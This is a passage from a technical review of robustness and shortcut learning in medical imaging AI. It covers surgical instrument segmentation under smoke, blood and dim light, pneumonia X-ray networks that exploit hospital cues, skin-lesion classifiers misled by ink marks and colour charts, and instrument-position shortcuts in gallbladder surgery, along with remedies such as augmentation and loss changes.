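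Mask2Former's remaining gap in dim light was 9.3 points, three times as large as UNet++'s. Lost information cannot explain most of that gap, because UNet++ scored 0.940 on the same images and Mask2Former gained another 4.6 points when it was trained on all conditions. UNet++'s smaller gap is therefore the better estimate of how much information the dim light destroyed.

Some simple physics suggests why dim light did more lasting damage. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Smoke*, use a standard model of haze:

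I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

J is the brightness of a pixel without smoke, I is the brightness the camera records, t is the share of light that gets through the smoke, and A is the brightness of the smoke. Suppose an instrument has a brightness of 0.6 and the tissue behind it 0.4, where 1 is the brightest value the camera can record. With A = 0.9 and t = 0.5, the camera records 0.75 and 0.65. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the difference shrinks from about 51 levels to 26. If there is no smoke but the lamp gives a tenth of its normal light, the camera records 0.06 and 0.04, which are only 5 levels apart. With camera noise of 3 levels, the instrument still stands out clearly in the smoke but hardly does in the dim light. Retraining can adapt a network to the new brightness levels, but it cannot remove the noise.

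Smoke that lets through only a tenth of the light would also reduce the difference to 5 levels, so the good recovery in smoke applies only to fog about as dense as the organisers used. The result for dim light likewise depends on how far they turned the lamp down. In the *CaRTS* recordings, which Ding and colleagues made with the same method, a transformer trained on clean video with simulated smoke scored 0.950 on clean test video, 0.930 in low light and 0.765 on blood, so blood was much harder than low light in that dataset.

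The organisers also measured how much footage of a difficult condition a network needs to close the performance gap, adding it to the clean training set in growing amounts. Smoke required about 1,300 frames, or 20% of the clean set, while blood required about 5,300, or 80%. Blood may need more examples because a pool of it can take any shape and hide any part of an instrument, whereas smoke varies in density and position. Adding only smoky footage also improved the scores on blood and in dim light. Few hospitals have thousands of annotated frames of heavy bleeding, so developers have looked for a way to create them artificially.

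### Simulated smoke and blood

Augmentation can supply imitations of the difficult conditions. The organisers combined ideas from the competition's entries into one recipe. For blood, they drew red ellipses and other covering shapes at random places. For smoke, they generated cloud-like patterns and blended them into the picture at random densities, which amounts to the haze formula with t varying from pixel to pixel. For dim light, they lowered brightness and contrast at random. (Researchers have applied the same principle to gallbladder surgery by pasting instruments into other positions and simulating other lighting.)

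They then added this recipe to UNet++ and, in separate runs, removed either the general augmentation or the pretraining. General augmentation is a standard set of random changes to colour, contrast and geometry, unrelated to surgery. Pretraining means starting from weights learned on a large collection of other images.

| UNet++, trained without real difficult video | Clean | Changed background | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
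|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General augmentation and pretraining | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| No general augmentation | 0.915 | 0.823 | 0.691 | 0.678 | 0.525 |
| No pretraining | 0.956 | 0.930 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.614 |
| Simulated conditions added | 0.971 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.850 |

General augmentation mattered most. Without it, UNet++ scored 24 points lower on blood and 26 lower in dim light, although none of the random changes imitated blood. Pretraining made little difference in smoke but added 12 points on blood and 17 in dim light. Without pretraining, Mask2Former did not learn the task and scored 0.308 in every condition. A network that marked every pixel as instrument would get this score if instruments filled about 18% of the picture.

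Training on simulated conditions improved results considerably further. It closed about three quarters of the gap between training on clean video and training on the fog-machine video in smoke, and a little over 40% of the corresponding gap in dim light. On blood, it had no measurable effect on UNet++, which already performed well, but it raised Mask2Former from 0.750 to 0.840, about half the gain from training on real footage with fake blood.

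Robustness hardly changed with network size when the organisers varied the depth of UNet++'s main component from 18 to 152 layers and tried Mask2Former in sizes from "tiny" to "large". Something other than size must therefore explain the differences between designs, such as the 18-point gap between UNet++ and nnU-Net on blood, but the organisers could not say what.

A repeat of the augmentation test used real recordings of gallbladder operations, in which a network had to draw a box around each instrument. Removing general augmentation lowered the detection score from 0.761 to 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding simulated blood and smoke to the general augmentation raised the score only from 0.761 to 0.778, and for some types of frame the gain was small enough to be random variation. The training videos already contained real blood and smoke, so the simulated versions helped less.

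### What the winning teams achieved

Ten teams submitted a working entry. No team reached the winning Dice score of 0.9394 given in the results summary, which is an average of the best scores for blood, smoke and dim light, whichever team achieved each one.

| Team | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Dim light | Average of the three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICVS-2AI | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.910 | 0.930 |
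| UBCRCL | 0.959 | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.903 | 0.929 |
| Best score in each condition | – | 0.942 | 0.966 | 0.910 | 0.939 |

A hospital can install one network, or perhaps run several if it has a reliable way to decide which to trust at each moment. The achievable figure is therefore about 0.930, still well above the 0.792 average of a U-Net with general augmentation.

ICVS-2AI trained a separate network to turn clear pictures into smoky ones, using 1,496 clear and 220 smoky images from real operations, and applied it to the competition's training video. A standard nnU-Net trained on the enlarged set had the best smoke score of all entries, the same score UNet++ reached with footage from the fog machine itself. It also scored 0.915 on blood and 0.910 in dim light, without augmentation for either. UBCRCL used a pretrained network to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera, and gave its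 own network this depth map along with the colours. The team also darkened its training pictures and added fog and random obstructions. Bad light might obscure an instrument's shape less than its colour, but the entry combined depth with augmentation, so the competition does not show how much the depth contributed.

Comparisons between teams are generally weak evidence, because the teams differed in many ways besides smoke simulation. Five teams that simulated smoke averaged 0.939 on smoky video, while the team AIMI, which did not, scored 0.863 despite having one of the best scores on clean video. This agrees with the controlled experiment. But VSI and Medical_Mechatronics also simulated smoke and scored only 0.615 and 0.567 on smoky video, because their networks were already poor on clean video.

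The competition's stated aim was robustness to "unforeseen but plausible" conditions, but it could not test this because the organisers announced smoke, blood and dim light in advance, and the two strongest teams built their entries around them. The organisers acknowledge that nobody knows how the entries would perform under conditions the teams had not prepared for, such as a fogged lens or glare from wet tissue. Their simulation recipe has the same limitation because they built it from those entries. The effects of general augmentation and pretraining are better evidence about unforeseen conditions, because neither was designed for smoke or blood.

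### Removing the smoke first

Another approach cleans the image before segmentation and leaves the segmentation network unchanged. In the competition, team SK used one network to remove simulated artefacts, then a second to mark the instruments. Its entry scored 0.901 on blood and 0.906 on smoke, but only 0.537 in dim light.

Lu and colleagues at Intuitive Surgical, the robot's manufacturer, tested smoke removal more directly. They placed pig organs in a sealed chamber, filled it with fog and then sucked the fog out, keeping the camera fixed. This gave 5,817 pairs of smoky and clear pictures. They trained their removal network on about 80,000 pairs with artificial smoke and compared it with eight existing methods. SAM 3 then marked the instruments in the cleaned pictures. They scored the marking by intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

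Without smoke removal, SAM 3 scored 81.15%. The new method raised this to 81.48%, or 81.81% after extra training on real fog. Of the eight existing methods, six lowered the score, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 0.16 points. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between pictures, which was about 17 points. Depth estimates from the two cameras had the smallest error when the smoke was left in. Lu and colleagues suggest that removing smoke can disturb the match between the left and right pictures.

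A smoke-removal program works from the same smoky frame as the network that follows it, so it cannot recover evidence that smoke has blocked in that frame. It can only make the frame look more like the training data, which helps little if the network already copes with smoke. The reference masks in this test also came from SAM 3, run on the clear frames, so the scores measure how much smoke changes SAM 3's output and don't capture its mistakes on clear frames. Surgeons may still find the cleaned video easier to work with.

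### Using the robot's joint readings

The robot's joint sensors also help locate the instruments, and smoke doesn't affect them. *CaRTS* uses the measured joint angles and a 3D model of the instruments to render them as the camera should see them. It compares the rendering with the real image, using features that a U-Net computes from each, and adjusts the angles to make the two more alike. After 30 to 50 rounds, the outline of the rendered instruments becomes the mask. *CaRTS* uses the real image only to correct the joint readings, which are slightly wrong because the arms flex.

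On a test sequence of 400 frames, this method scored 0.934 on clean video and an average of 0.918 over dim light, blood, smoke and changed background. The best network that used only the picture scored 0.950 and 0.867. Drawing the instruments from the uncorrected joint readings alone scored 0.894. The method holds up well because these readings give it a good first guess even when the picture is useless. Joint readings do not guarantee robustness, however. An earlier method that fed both the drawn outline and the picture into a network fell from 0.949 on clean video to 0.550 on video with blood.

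Speed is the main obstacle. The original method processed about one frame every three seconds. *Rethinking Causality-driven Robot Tool Segmentation with Temporal Constraints* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cut the rounds of adjustment from 50 to 5 by using the fact that an arm moves little between frames. Its scores were slightly better, but it still processed fewer than two frames a second. Both versions also assume that nothing covers the instruments. This was true in the recordings, where the arms moved through free space, but it would often be false in surgery, where a grasper can disappear behind the tissue it is lifting.

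### What the repeated motion leaves out

The experiment isolates smoke by separating it from the tool, but in real surgery the two are linked. In the competition's videos the instruments never touched the tissue, so they never cut, burned or lifted it. A fog machine spreads haze, which resembles the later stage of surgical smoke that Liang and colleagues describe, but it does not produce a plume at the tip of the hook. The tissue came from animals and the blood was fake, so the blood's colour, its flow and the way it clings to metal may differ from those in an operation. Each test video also contained only one difficulty, whereas the robot treating the spleen had trouble when smoke, arcing and blood occurred together.

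The recovery after retraining may be overestimated for the same reason. The networks were retrained and tested with the same fog machine and the same kind of fake blood. In a hospital, a network trained on video of bleeding from past operations would have to handle bleeding in new patients, with a different surgeon controlling the camera.

The test set is also small. Its 5,400 frames in the three difficult conditions come from only three 30-second motions, all recorded with the same arrangement of camera and robot. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, and the left and right cameras capture nearly the same scene. Each baseline score comes from five training runs, which measure the variation due to training but not the variation due to camera position. The gap between UNet++'s 0.782 and 0.940 in dim light is large enough to be meaningful despite this uncertainty, but the 0.001 gap between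 the two leading teams' averages is too small, and each team's entry had only one run.

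## Hospital markers in X-rays and ink marks in skin photographs

The fog and dim light in the robot experiment had no connection with where the instruments were, so they could shift the data or hide evidence but could not give the answer away. In hospital archives, recording conditions often do go along with the diagnosis. Researchers first documented the resulting shortcuts in networks that read still images, mainly chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin. (Surgical video has similar ones, such as the side of the picture on which an instrument usually appears.)

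### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues wrote *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had tested X-ray networks at hospitals outside the training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The researchers trained a convolutional network on NIH images, Mount Sinai images and both together, and tested each version on X-rays not used in its training. The table gives the AUROC.

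| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the jointly trained network did about as well as the network trained there alone, so its 0.931 overstates the improvement. The AUROC compares random sick patients with random healthy ones, and in the pooled test set the two often come from different hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images from NIH. If ties count as half, a rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one has an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, higher than any of their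 networks scored within a single hospital system.

The jointly trained network scored 0.815 in Indiana, above both single-hospital networks but far below its pooled score of 0.931. Pooling therefore did no visible harm at this third site, but the pooled score overstated how well the network would work there. Indiana is a weak test, though, because only 39 of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

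### From recognising the hospital to relying on it

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to an answer, showed that the corners strongly influenced the network's predictions. Technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differed between sites. But the network could also identify the hospital without the tokens. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, any one of 36 regions, on average, was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

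Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use these image differences to predict pneumonia.

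None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test that, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
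|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital gave no information about the disease, the network did equally well on the pooled hospitals and on Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The experiment changes p(z | y) but not how each hospital makes its images, so the rise is good evidence that the network exploited the hospital's identity. The fall in Indiana is less certain because its confidence intervals are wide. It could also have another cause, since a network that sees almost all its sick patients from one hospital learns from less varied examples of the disease.

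The experiment does not identify the cue, which could be the token, the scanner or the hospital's file compression. The heat maps cannot identify it either, because they come from the network that predicts the hospital, not the one that predicts pneumonia. Some differences between the hospitals also reflected how ill the patients were or how pneumonia was labelled. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. A direct test would alter the token, leave the lungs unchanged and check whether the pneumonia score changed.

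Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, explain how an audit based on correlations can mislead. If a model judges pneumonia only from the lungs, but the audit uses images from a hospital where the corner marker happens to accompany the disease, the model's answers will correlate with a marker it doesn't use. They reproduced the problem with artificial pictures in which a false cue, such as an object's colour, went with one answer in training and the opposite answer in the audit. A correlation-based audit got the direction of the cue's effect right in 18% of 60 trials. Their own method, which estimates how the output responds to small changes in the model's internal features, got it right in 92%. In an earlier test, their method had failed for cues that depend on an object's position in the picture.

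### Ink marks and melanoma scores

Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a device that reduces interfering light, and sometimes outline the area of interest with a surgical pen. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how the ink affects a network trained on more than 120,000 skin images and already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with gentian violet marks, and also cropped the images to remove the marks.

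| Image | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped away | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Each lesion served as its own control, so differences between patients cannot explain the 41 extra false alarms. The share of harmless moles that the network correctly classified as benign fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUROC fell much less, probably because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas.

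Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanoma images in the training set may have contained ink more often than images of harmless moles, which would make the ink a shortcut. The paired photographs cannot confirm this, because a network might also respond badly to ink that it had rarely seen, which would be a distribution shift. Cropping the marked photographs led to fewer false alarms than the unmarked photographs produced, so the surrounding skin or the size of the lesion in the frame probably influenced the score too.

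### Colour charts, inserted and removed

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images. They found colour calibration patches in 8,973 of 19,298 images of benign lesions (46%) and in none of 2,506 images of malignant ones, so the patches are a cue that a lesion is benign. They trained a standard convolutional network on 80% of the images. On the held-out images, it correctly classified 75.0% of the benign lesions, but only 53.7% when the researchers excluded images with patches.

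They then edited the test images. They removed charts with a second network that fills a masked area with artificial skin, and inserted charts by cutting them out of benign images and pasting them next to malignant lesions. They also retrained the classifier on images with every chart removed. The table shows the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
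|---|---|---|
| Benign, with chart | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Benign, chart removed | 78.8 | 99.3 |
| Malignant, without chart | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Malignant, chart inserted | 19.1 | 51.2 |

Inserting a chart made the original network miss most of the cancers. Nauta and colleagues write that 69.5% of the correctly classified malignant images switched from malignant to benign classifications, but their table shows that this is the share of all malignant images. The share among correctly classified malignant images was about 78%.

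Retraining almost eliminated the effect of removing a chart, but performance still fell by about 33 points when one was inserted. The inserted charts had not covered important parts of the picture, because filling the same areas with artificial skin caused no comparable drop. Nauta and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, since the retrained network had never seen a chart. Pasting charts at random into both benign and malignant training images might work better, because the network would see charts that carried no information about the diagnosis. Both repairs require developers to know what the cue is and to be able to cut it out of the picture.

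### Weak links and unfamiliar images

The charts' link with the diagnosis was unusually strong. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) studied weaker links in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*. They use "correlation shift" for a change in the link between a cue and the label, which corresponds to the shortcut case in this report. They use "diversity shift" for test images that contain patterns absent from training, as in a plain shift.

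Researchers added a small coloured square to the border of every training image for networks that separated melanoma from benign lesions. The square's colour matched the diagnosis in 52% to 80% of images, depending on the training set, where 50% means no link. When the test images used the same colours but changed the link, performance fell steadily as the training link grew stronger, and the fall was already visible between 52% and 60%. When the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours, the strength of the training link hardly affected performance. The networks had therefore also learned to recognise the lesions, but they used the squares whenever they were available.

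A single weak cue changes few diagnoses. If the lesion itself indicates a 70% chance of melanoma, and the square has the colour that accompanied benign lesions 60% of the time, combining the two gives 61%. But five independent cues of that strength, all pointing to a benign lesion, would lower the chance to 24%. Bissoto and colleagues warn about this accumulation because nobody can label every weak cue in a medical archive.

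They also found that networks relied less on the squares when the test images differed from the training images in other ways. In tests on everyday photographs, the effect of the training link was 16% smaller on unfamiliar kinds of object when the colours kept their meaning, and 10% smaller when they did not. This does not show that more varied training data would reduce reliance on a shortcut, because the researchers varied only the test images.

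These results seem to conflict with those of Sreekumar and Boddeti, whose networks mostly ignored a false link until it held for about 99% of the training points. But the true rule in that study was simple, and diagnosing melanoma is hard. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested the role of difficulty by stacking two pictures, with the false cue on top and the real evidence below. The cue matched the label in every training example. When the cue was a handwritten digit and the evidence was clothing, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, once the researchers blanked out the digits. When the cue was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than the clothing, accuracy stayed at 99%. Medical images tend to have the harmful combination of easy false cues, such as tokens, ink and charts, and hard diagnoses, such as pneumonia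 and melanoma.

### Chest drains and larger pretrained models

Some shortcuts come from medical care. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect the condition. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains but 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. As Zech and colleagues had pointed out, such a network could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a drain. It might still pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals, because they use drains too.

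Researchers still use data that contain these cues. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists ink, rulers, hair and dark borders in ISIC 2019, a widely used set of 25,331 skin images. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that heat maps for another collection of skin images consistently highlight a ruler in the upper right corner. The paper attributes this to the heat-map method's strong response to sharp edges, so the highlighting alone is weak evidence that the network's answers depend on the ruler.

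*RoentMod* (2025) describes a system that edits real chest X-rays to test for shortcuts, and concludes that current networks trained to detect many findings at once may use them. It suggests that they may do so because one finding can stand in for another that often accompanies it.

Larger pretrained models can have the same problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model pretrained on several large collections of X-rays and on medical text. They trained simple classifiers on its features to detect collapsed lungs, which reached an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. They interpret their results, including a rise in confidence in the later layers, as signs of shortcut learning.

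This evidence is weak. If both the sick and the healthy patients in the first group had drains, as the published counts suggest, the drain could not help the network rank them. A network that detected only drains would score 0.5 in each group, so the small gap between the groups doesn't show whether the network relied on drains. Confidence also rose in the later layers for sick patients without drains. Software supplied the drain labels for the healthy patients, and when the researchers inspected five images labelled as having no drain, they found a drain in three.

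The evidence from pathology is broader. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes PathoROB, a test of 20 pretrained models on 99,392 tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biological type. When researchers deliberately linked the centre to the label, errors increased as the technical cues became more accessible.

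Commercial models that accept both images and text are harder to examine. Janizek and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding example cases to the prompt made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, better at judging skin lesions on darker skin and worse on lighter skin. The cause was unclear. Janizek and colleagues' own method requires access to a model's internal features, so they studied an open model with similar behaviour instead. A hospital could test any model that accepts its images by inserting or removing a marker, which requires no such access.

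## Instrument position and light direction in gallbladder surgery

In surgical video, the false clue can be the surgeon's own instrument, which is harder to remove than a metal token in an X-ray or a colour chart in a skin photograph because it appears in almost every frame and covers part of the tissue. Surgeons cut where they believe it is safe, and they point the light at the same place. A network that should recognise safe tissue by its anatomy can therefore get much of the answer from the instrument and the light. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, measured this effect in a network for gallbladder surgery and tested ways to reduce it.

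They know of no earlier study that focused on shortcuts in surgical video. *Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?* came close. In that paper, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined networks that recognise surgical actions and concluded that core and spurious attributes were the key to better performance.

### The task and the data

In a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, surgeons remove the gallbladder through small incisions while watching video from a camera inside the abdomen. They have to cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The typical serious error is to mistake the main duct for the cystic duct. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of major bile duct injury at about 0.15% to 0.36%. It cites an analysis of 252 such injuries that attributed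 97% primarily to a visual illusion. A network that colours safe and dangerous areas on the surgeon's screen might prevent some of these errors, but none of the studies in the review showed that injuries fell.

The network that Protserov and colleagues tested labels every pixel as safe to dissect, dangerous to dissect, or background. It is a SegFormer, one of the transformers from the robot competition, and takes images only 128 pixels high. The data are 2,627 images from 289 videos, recorded at 136 institutions in 37 countries, with the zones outlined in each image. Instruments are visible in 2,473 images (94%). The data were split by video, with 201 for training, 43 for validation and 45 for testing.

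### Why another hospital's videos reward the shortcut

The pneumonia networks relied on differences between hospitals, so X-rays from a third hospital could expose the problem. Data from a new hospital are less likely to expose a network's reliance on instrument position, because experienced surgeons everywhere keep their instruments in the safe zone. In the earlier notation, where y is the map of zones and z is the instrument's position, p(z | y) is much the same at the new hospital as in the training data.

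Suppose experienced surgeons at every hospital keep the instrument's tip inside the safe zone in 90% of frames. A network that marks the area around the tip as safe will then locate the zone correctly in 90% of their frames, both at the training hospitals and elsewhere. With a trainee whose tip is in the safe zone in 60% of frames, the network will be correct in 60%. An external test therefore won't reveal the shortcut unless it includes surgeons who often place the tip outside the safe zone.

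Protserov and colleagues did not directly test this claim about other hospitals, because they split their data by video rather than by institution. But their data came from 136 institutions, and the network still depended on the instruments, even though developers usually hope that such variety will remove a shortcut.

An expert can also put the instrument in the wrong place. A surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct will hold the instrument at the main duct, and a network that follows the instrument will then mark the main duct as safe. The surgeon's own mistake is thus presented as if it were an independent judgment. Given the figure of 97%, this may be the most important case.

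Cosma and colleagues describe a study that gives some indirect evidence about an earlier model of safe and dangerous zones. The study applied the model to 11 videos of operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Instruments touched tissue outside the model's safe zone more often in the operations with injuries, so the safe zone did not simply follow the instruments. If it followed them partly, the study would have undercounted the unsafe contacts. The model's F1 score for safe zones fell from 0.70 in internal testing to 0.58 in external validation, so external tests can reveal other weaknesses in such a model, even though following the instruments would raise its score in those tests.

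### Comparing frames that differ in instrument position

A network that ignored the instruments would give the same answer for two frames that differ only in where the instruments are. Protserov and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. They chose 23 short clips from the test videos in which the instruments moved and the tissue hardly did.
2. They outlined the instruments in every frame with Track Anything, a program that follows an object after a user has marked it, and checked the outlines by hand.
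3. They took one frame every tenth of a second and paired each frame with every other frame of the clip. A five-second clip would give 50 frames and 1,225 pairs.
4. For each pair, they computed the Hausdorff distance between the instruments, which is the largest distance from any point of one shape to the nearest point of the other. They also computed the mean squared difference between the pixels outside the instruments, which shows how much the background changed.
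5. They kept the 50 pairs per clip that best combined a large instrument distance with a small background difference.
6. They ran the network on both frames of each pair and measured how well the two predictions agreed.

The measure of agreement is the Dice score, averaged over the three classes:

consistency = (1/3) · Σ 2 · |P_c ∩ Q_c| / (|P_c| + |Q_c|), summed over the classes c

P_c is the set of pixels the network assigns to class c in one frame, and Q_c is the corresponding set in the other. The Dice score suits this purpose because swapping the two frames does not change it. The researchers could not score the predictions against expert outlines because each video has at most ten annotated images, spread evenly over its length.

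Averaging Dice scores over the classes can make a large change in the safe zone look small. Suppose the network labels 100 pixels as safe, 200 as dangerous and 700 as background in both frames. If the instrument moves and the safe zone moves with it, perhaps only 50 safe, 180 dangerous and 660 background pixels keep their label. The Dice scores are then 0.50, 0.90 and 0.94, which average 0.78, although half of the safe zone has moved.

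The network trained in the ordinary way had an average consistency per clip of 0.668 to 0.970, with a mean of 0.873. The shortcut probably does not explain all of the gap to 1. Moving an instrument uncovers some tissue and hides other tissue, so a network that used only anatomy could reasonably change its answer. The background also moves a little. Pairs of frames with the instrument in nearly the same place would show how much inconsistency to expect from small background changes alone. Without such a reference, differences between networks are more informative than the absolute scores.

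### Pasting instruments into the training images

The main remedy was to augment the training images with pasted instruments. The researchers cut 215 pictures of scalpels, graspers and cautery tools out of the training videos and pasted them at random positions and angles. A pasted instrument's position is unrelated to the safe zone's, so a network that relies on instruments makes more errors during training. In separate runs, the researchers pasted one, two or three instruments into each image. They also pasted black instrument-shaped patches to check whether any benefit came merely from covering part of the image. One pasted instrument covered 6% of the image on average, and two covered 11.5%.

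The table gives the consistency scores for the 23 clips. Its last two rows are general remedies for shortcuts that use no pasting.

| Training method | Lowest clip | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.668 | 0.873 |
| One black shape | 0.674 | 0.876 |
| Two black shapes | 0.652 | 0.879 |
| One instrument | 0.698 | 0.893 |
| Two instruments | 0.765 | 0.908 |
| Three instruments | 0.780 | 0.897 |
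| Last layer retrained | 0.667 | 0.872 |
| Modified loss | 0.714 | 0.897 |

Two pasted instruments raised the mean score by 3.5 points and the lowest by almost 10, though the lowest score may come from a different clip each time. The black shapes made almost no difference, so the instruments' realistic appearance mattered.

The gains may have levelled off because each added instrument weakens the link between instruments and the safe zone less than the one before. Pasting leaves the surgeon's real instrument where it was. Suppose the real instrument is in the safe zone in 90% of images, and a pasted one lands there 10% of the time. With one pasted instrument, an instrument picked at random from the image is in the safe zone 50% of the time. This falls to 37% with two and 30% with three. Each added instrument also covers more of the tissue.

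A network might also learn to recognize pasted instruments, perhaps by their edges, and ignore only those. However, the network improved on the consistency test, which uses real instruments that a surgeon moved, so at least part of what it learned carried over to real instruments.

The network trained with one pasted instrument was more consistent than the ordinary network on 18 of the 23 clips (one-sided paired t-test, p = 0.016), and the network trained with two was more consistent on 19 (p = 0.00005). Protserov and colleagues write in their discussion that the augmented network failed to improve on six clips, but by these counts the number is five with one pasted instrument and four with two. The six may come from their third comparison, in which the network trained with two instruments did better than the network trained with one on 17 of 23 clips (p = 0.014). They looked at the six clips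 by hand and found no clear cause.

These p-values reflect variation between clips but not between training runs. For each method, the researchers trained networks with several settings and tested the one that did best on the validation set. Training the same network again can change its score, as the repeated runs on robot video showed. The gap between two instruments and no augmentation is fairly convincing, because the network with one instrument scored between them. The gaps of about one point between two instruments, three instruments and the modified loss could easily come from differences between training runs.

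The researchers also automated the test by training a second network to outline instruments. They applied it to two further videos and compared frames up to five seconds apart. The network trained with pasted instruments was always more consistent than the ordinary one, and its advantage grew with the distance between the instruments. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but two videos are a small sample. The instrument-outlining network could also supply more cut-outs for pasting without manual work.

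### Retraining the last layer and changing the loss

Developers can paste a false clue into training images only if they know what it is. Protserov and colleagues tried two general remedies, which require less knowledge.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training a network as usual, keeping the layers that compute its features, and retraining only the final layer on a small dataset that represents all groups equally. The idea is that the ordinary network has already learned both the true evidence and the false clue but weights them badly. Retraining the final layer did not improve mean consistency for instrument position, which was 0.872 compared with 0.873 for the ordinary network.

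One likely reason comes from *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), which applied the method to skin images where colour charts accompany only benign lesions. Some network features responded only to the lesion and some only to the chart, but others responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the chart when one was present. The retrained layer still used some of these mixed features. If features in the surgical network also mix instrument and tissue, reweighting them cannot separate the two.

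After Le and colleagues' retraining, accuracy on lesions without a chart rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for malignant lesions but fell from 94.3% to 77.7% for benign ones. Fewer than one in eight of the original training images were malignant, compared with half of the retraining images. Much of the change could therefore be a general tendency to classify lesions as malignant more often, which moving the classification threshold would also produce.

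Suitable data for retraining are scarce in surgery too. Only 154 of the 2,627 images have no instruments, and images from experienced surgeons seldom show an instrument in the dangerous zone.

The other remedy changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin m to explain why networks can rely on a shortcut even when the true evidence is perfect. The margin is the network's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so it is large when the network is confidently right. The standard loss for one example is

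log(1 + e^(−m))

This is 0.31 for a margin of 1, 0.05 for a margin of 3 and 0.007 for a margin of 5. It never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the margins, and some can be far larger than others without mattering much.

A simple network might add up the true evidence, with weight a, and the shortcut, with weight b. Its margin is a + b where the shortcut agrees with the label and a − b where it disagrees. These are equal only if b is 0, so a network with the same margin on every example cannot be using the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs that also contain noise, provided there are more examples than input variables. Their modified losses are lowest at a chosen margin and rise on either side of it, which pushes all margins towards that value.

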